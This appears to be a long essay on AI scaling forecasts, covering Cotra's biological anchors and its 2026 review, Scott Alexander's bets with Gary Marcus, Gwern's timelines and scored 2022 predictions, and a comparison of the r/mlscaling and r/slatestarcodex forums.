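The best-known timeline argument on ACX came from Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report Alexander reviewed in 2022 under the title "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". Cotra made several guesses at the compute needed to train a human-level AI, most of them based on biology, and took a weighted average. One guess started from the processing power of the human brain, another from all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, and worked out when developers could afford that much compute, with the answer centred on the 2050s.

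The index page *Gwern* doesn't list this review among the ACX posts that name him. Cotra and Gwern both expected more compute to produce general AI, but the idea of using the brain's processing power as a benchmark is older than either of them. Gwern had encountered it in Moravec and Kurzweil, so the similarity between their forecasts doesn't show that one influenced the other.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that they would have another child if their estimated AI timeline went back up to 30 years, and would have had none if it had already been 10 years when they were deciding. Another expected AI later than Cotra did because, they said, nobody knew what to train a brain-sized network on. The pretraining thesis was an answer to that question, and GPT-3 had been out for almost two years.

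The essay's own argument came closest to appearing on ACX in another 2022 post, "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI risk researchers, were arguing about whether AI would improve abruptly or gradually. A participant named Matthew treated the GPT models as a predictable continuation of a trend. Gwern complained that no one can tell from a straight line on a graph of loss at what point a model will be able to hack computers, and added that he had already said so in the scaling essay. Alexander quoted a reply by Gwern and, according to *Gwern*, found Gwern's view more interesting, because it mattered a great deal that the trend had continued. Alexander still thought that Christiano's case for gradual progress stood.

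On 12 February 2026, Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Cotra had "nailed the scaling hypothesis" and did not mention Gwern. He judged that the model's structure had held up but that one number had made its predicted date wrong. Cotra had found a paper in which the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra thought progress towards general AI might be slower and used about 30%, but the real figure was about 200%.

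Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. John Crox, who had reviewed a later version of the model, put in the measured rates and got 2030.

The post mentions nostalgebraist, who had objected that Cotra's model mainly assumed chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thought this was the wrong target. But nostalgebraist had also noticed, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition, and that turned out to be the important weakness.

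On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also returned to Yudkowsky's prediction that researchers would find a new paradigm before Cotra's date. Alexander thought none had appeared by 2026. In his view, the reasoning models of 2024 had visibly bent the trend but were not the sort of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. This is close to Gwern's position in 2020, though Alexander reached it by checking Cotra's forecast.

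### Marcus and the picture bet

On 7 June 2022 Alexander published "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", which took up a question that Gwern and nostalgebraist had left open, whether making a model larger fixes its mistakes. He was replying to Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had written The Gradient's essay on GPT-2. Marcus collected absurd answers from language models as evidence that they lacked understanding, and he didn't expect larger models to gain it. Scene Wiki's *GPT-3* quotes Alexander's main result, that a newer version of GPT-3 gave unambiguously right answers to four of six prompts that the original had failed.

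This was weaker evidence about size than the title suggests. OpenAI had trained the newer version to follow instructions and hadn't said that it was larger, so some of the improvement may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. Marking the answers also took judgement. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, readers discussed a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, in which the model wrote that the ash made the drink more bitter and the narrator poured it away. One reader said they would have predicted much the same, while another noted that nobody had said the cigarette was lit.

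Alexander also bet a reader that image generators would overcome a similar weakness within three years. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, muddled requests with several details, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. That September he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim when readers pointed out mistakes in the pictures. In July 2025 he claimed victory again with pictures from a newer OpenAI model, and this time the claim stood.

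*Gwern* lists both "My Bet" and the 2025 post, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet", but not Alexander's second reply to Marcus, "Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling". The outcome of the bet, which Gwern judged, shows that the weakness was temporary. It can't show that size removed the weakness, because developers had also changed the design of image generators. Gwern had blamed some of DALL·E 2's failings on deliberate trade-offs by its makers.

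### Gwern's own timeline

Until about 2010, Gwern expected human-level AI after 2050. The scaling essay's footnote gave a date of 2027. In May 2022, Gwern mentioned forecasts for 2029 and warned that they would not hold if China invaded Taiwan, because a war might destroy the chip factories there and set back progress for years. By his 2024 interview with Patel, Gwern was planning around 2028.

Gwern's planning date isn't necessarily his best guess, since someone deciding whether to start a long project may prepare for AI to arrive early without thinking that most likely. Even so, his date had moved by more than two decades. By 2022, Cotra had also moved hers, to 2040. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, which places Gwern's date at the early end.

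## What is r/mlscaling, and how far does it overlap with r/slatestarcodex?

r/mlscaling is a Reddit forum for research on very large neural networks. Gwern announced it on 30 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper and four days after he had noted in his essay that no new model came near GPT-3. He posted the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. It has 21 points and no comments there, according to LessWrong's *Scaling Laws*, an index of posts on the subject. Nostalgebraist's July 2022 post on the implications of Chinchilla, in the same index, has 425 points and 129 comments.

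### What belongs on r/mlscaling

*ML Scaling Subreddit*, Gwern's description of the forum, limits it to AI work "involving big numbers", such as billions of parameters, millions of training examples or petaflops of computing power, and gives GPT-3 as an example. He compares this research to high-energy physics because it needs specialised methods, large investments and consortia, and notes that most machine-learning research is much smaller. The largest models did need enormous investments, but single companies mostly paid for them, rather than groups of institutions sharing one machine.

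Gwern lists the topics as questions. A few are technical, such as how people build these systems and why they work. Others concern who is building them, what resources exist, who will pay, what the systems are good for and what global consequences they will have. The list doesn't include whether large models work at all. A sceptic could still post a relevant paper, but the description assumes that the approach deserves attention, which was unusual at the time. As late as May 2022, Gwern thought most deep-learning researchers had no interest in scaling and many were extremely hostile to it.

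The description lists no moderators or rules of conduct. Posts can carry labels, which Reddit calls flair. One of these, "Hist", is for the history of the field, and Gwern links to a search for it from his site. Members' historical interests go back well before deep learning, and one thread is about a dataset from 1961. In October 2021 Gwern also published a bibliography of scaling research on his site, for people who wanted something more compact than a constantly growing subreddit.

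r/mlscaling had 11,583 subscribers in December 2024, according to a mirror of Reddit. The figure is a poor measure of activity because it includes people who subscribed and never came back. In September 2025 Reddit began replacing subscriber counts with weekly visitors and contributions, so newer figures aren't comparable.

### How r/slatestarcodex differs

r/slatestarcodex grew up around a writer, not a research question. In a February 2019 post, which SSC Podcast (2019) also carried, Alexander recalled that a reader had started the forum to discuss the blog and related topics. Arguments about Trump, gender and race soon began to take over. The moderators, who had made Alexander an honorary colleague, confined those subjects to a single thread. Most of the forum went back to cognitive science, medicine and other calmer subjects, but the thread itself became a busy venue for political argument.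 At Alexander's request the moderators closed it in 2019, and it moved to a new forum called TheMotte. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *De-sneering my life*, described Alexander's role on r/slatestarcodex as little more than that of a figurehead.

The two forums therefore suit different posts. A paper on training a trillion-parameter model fits r/mlscaling even if only specialists can follow it. On r/slatestarcodex, the same paper has to interest people who came for a psychiatrist's blog, and it competes with posts on medicine and social science. An essay on how AI will affect someone's career would suit r/slatestarcodex better, unless it discussed large-scale training.

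### Do the same people use both?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the overlap. Researchers do have a standard way to calculate one. *Identifying Competition and Mutualism Between Online Groups* (2021) counts how many comments each user wrote in each subreddit, which gives every subreddit a long list of numbers, one per user. After compressing the lists, the method compares them by cosine similarity. Without the compression step, the overlap between forums a and b is

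o = Σ nᵤₐnᵤᵦ / (√Σ nᵤₐ² × √Σ nᵤᵦ²)

where nᵤₐ is the number of comments by user u in forum a, nᵤᵦ is the same user's number in forum b, and each sum runs over all users. The result is 0 if the forums have no commenters in common and 1 if every user divides their comments among the same people's shares in both, that is, if the two lists are proportional.

A single prolific user can change the overlap score a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose each forum has 100 commenters of its own who write 10 comments each, and the two forums share one more person, who writes 100 comments in each. The top of the fraction is 100 × 100 = 10,000, the bottom is 20,000, and the overlap is 0.5. If the shared person writes only 10 comments in each forum, the overlap drops to about 0.01, even though the forums still share one person. Gwern has posted in both forums, so even a high score could mostly reflect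 him, and his presence alone doesn't show how many others use both.

Some versions of the measure handle this better. *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) uses TF-IDF weighting, which gives less weight to users who comment in many subreddits. But its data end before April 2020, and r/mlscaling didn't exist until that October. It also covers only the 10,000 subreddits with the most comments, which can exclude small specialist forums. *Niche Dynamics in Complex Online Community Ecosystems* (2025) divides each user's contributions to a subreddit by those of its most active account. This puts large and small forums on the same scale, but dividing every user's count by the same number doesn't change the cosine similarity between two subreddits, so a dominant user stays dominant. The study grouped subreddits with similar users into 1,949 clusters and left 9,833 subreddits unclustered.

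All these methods miss people who read without commenting. A survey could reach them, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) comes with a public spreadsheet of answers, though Alexander removed or grouped some of them to protect anonymity. But because it samples the blog's readers, such a survey could at best estimate how many of them use r/mlscaling, not how many r/mlscaling users read the blog. The blog's commenters are also not the same group as r/slatestarcodex's. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said they seldom joined the discussions there and spent much more time on r/slatestarcodex, where they found people thoughtful and reasonably fair.

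### Shared links and shared arguments

Gwern links to r/mlscaling in his own writing. *The Scaling Hypothesis* recommends the subreddit for more research on the subject. In a newsletter, Gwern (2021) put his AI links under the heading "Matters Of Scale" and linked the heading to the forum. An r/slatestarcodex reader who followed a link to the essay could reach r/mlscaling in two clicks. It is not known how many did, and these links don't show that users of either forum regularly posted material from the other. The r/slatestarcodex threads about GPT-3 from summer 2020 predate r/mlscaling by months, so they can't count as exchange between the two.

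The evidence for shared arguments is better. SSC readers knew Nostalgebraist's "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" from Alexander's post, and Gwern cites it at the start of his best-known r/mlscaling forecast as an example of what he says was the consensus in 2020. Both communities also argued about how much of AI's progress came from hardware. Gwern told r/mlscaling in 2022 that this progress was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". His example was automated architecture search, in which programs try out many network designs. He had once hoped it would turn compute into better AI without human experts, but concluded that developers would have done better to use the compute to enlarge a standard model.

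Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast had a different emphasis, because her largest error was underestimating how much algorithms would improve. The two views may be closer than they look, since an algorithm that reaches the same result with less compute also makes better use of hardware. But people could share this argument without using the same forum, because versions of it appeared on Gwern's website, LessWrong and Alexander's blogs.

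### "GPT-3 2nd Anniversary"

In May 2022 Gwern posted "GPT-3 2nd Anniversary" on r/mlscaling, looking back over two years of scaling and forecasting the next two. He later republished it on his site as *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and added verdicts in square brackets, some dated 2025. The new version links to a review of the forecasts, which someone else posted on r/mlscaling on 4 October 2024.

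The forecasts are hard to score strictly because Gwern gave no probabilities and warned that most of what people were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years but not within two. So it makes sense to check the forecasts at two dates: May 2024, when the two years ended, and late 2026.

Gwern expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their best models. He thought these companies would use the models out of sight, for instance to rank search results, and startups would build the striking applications. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Gwern now calls this forecast "the most important wrong prediction".

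In his defence, he says that nobody, even at OpenAI, realised how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient website would be. This excuses him for not foreseeing ChatGPT, but not for assuming that the companies would stay cautious after a competitor had succeeded by taking the risk. Gwern made a similar mistake in 2020, when he expected Google and DeepMind to go on doubting scaling until it was too late. But he was right about startups, since OpenAI set off the change.

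**Model size.** He predicted that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model. He expected developers to follow Chinchilla and train models of that size on more text instead of making them bigger. This has held up well. No leading developer has disclosed a larger dense model, although several no longer disclose their models' sizes. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3.

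Total parameter counts kept rising because developers turned to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gwern had thought such models might finally become useful. He had also thought few people would get to experiment with fully trained models on PaLM's scale, but Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1.

Gwern considered video generation expensive but not fundamentally difficult, and predicted that AI would succeed at it next. He added that whoever managed it probably wouldn't publish the trained model. In February 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which made clips of up to a minute, and kept the model private. But Tencent and Alibaba published downloadable video models within about a year.

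For music, he predicted only that somebody would get around to it. Two startups, Suno and Udio, did so within the two years, and record companies then sued them. AI-generated music has since become common but not very popular. The streaming service Deezer (October 2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they account for only 1–3% of streams.

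Gwern thought there would be at least one unexpected shift, and tentatively suggested that it might come in mathematics. Language models could write code, reason in steps and draw on mathematical knowledge in ordinary text. Programs had also proved many theorems from existing collections and solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He concluded that automated theorem proving might be about to advance suddenly.

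It took more than two years. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2024, and systems from both DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold a year later. By 2026 AI was doing research mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The mathematics guess was probably Gwern's best, but he listed it as a wildcard, and he now gives ChatGPT as the surprise that fulfilled the prediction.

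He expected no major progress in self-driving cars, even if AI became very good at robotics. Cars couldn't run the largest models, they had to be extremely reliable to be safe, and the existing companies had too much invested in old hardware and software. He thought any breakthrough might come from a new company that believed in scaling.

After two years this was debatable. California had allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, but Cruise lost its permit two months later after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Since then the forecast has failed. Waymo reported more than 200,000 paid rides a week in February 2025 and, a year later, more than 400,000. Waymo is also one of the established companies, and the one Gwern had criticised for never explaining its caution.

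Gwern called China "overrated probably". Samples from Chinese models had disappointed him, and he thought Xi Jinping was damaging the country's technology industry. American companies led in May 2024 and still lead, but by much less than he implied. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American downloadable model was about six months behind.

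One of Gwern's corrections counts against him here. He had doubted that Chinese work on mixture-of-experts models was worth much, and later confirmed that much of it wasn't. He then explained that the successful designs of 2025 activate many small experts alongside a part that is always in use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a design of that kind in January 2024.

Gwern has also judged several of the more technical forecasts himself:

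| Forecast in May 2022 | Gwern's later note |
|---|---|
| The largest image models will resist adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool them) without special defences | Not yet proven, and researchers have abandoned the question |
| Models that train continuously will keep learning without losing old skills | Research strongly supports it, but developers don't use it yet |
| Deep learning will take over from older methods on tables of data | Largely true, though specialists in the older methods deny it |
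| Simple networks without attention may replace transformers | Still plausible, but they remain clearly worse in practice |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many different tasks, may generalise remarkably | Unknown, because Google moved DeepMind's effort to Gemini after ChatGPT |

Most of these notes keep the original idea and explain its absence by what researchers chose to work on. That may be fair for Gato, since a company can cancel a project for reasons unrelated to its merits. It is less convincing for continual learning, because developers would have a strong commercial reason to adopt a method that worked.
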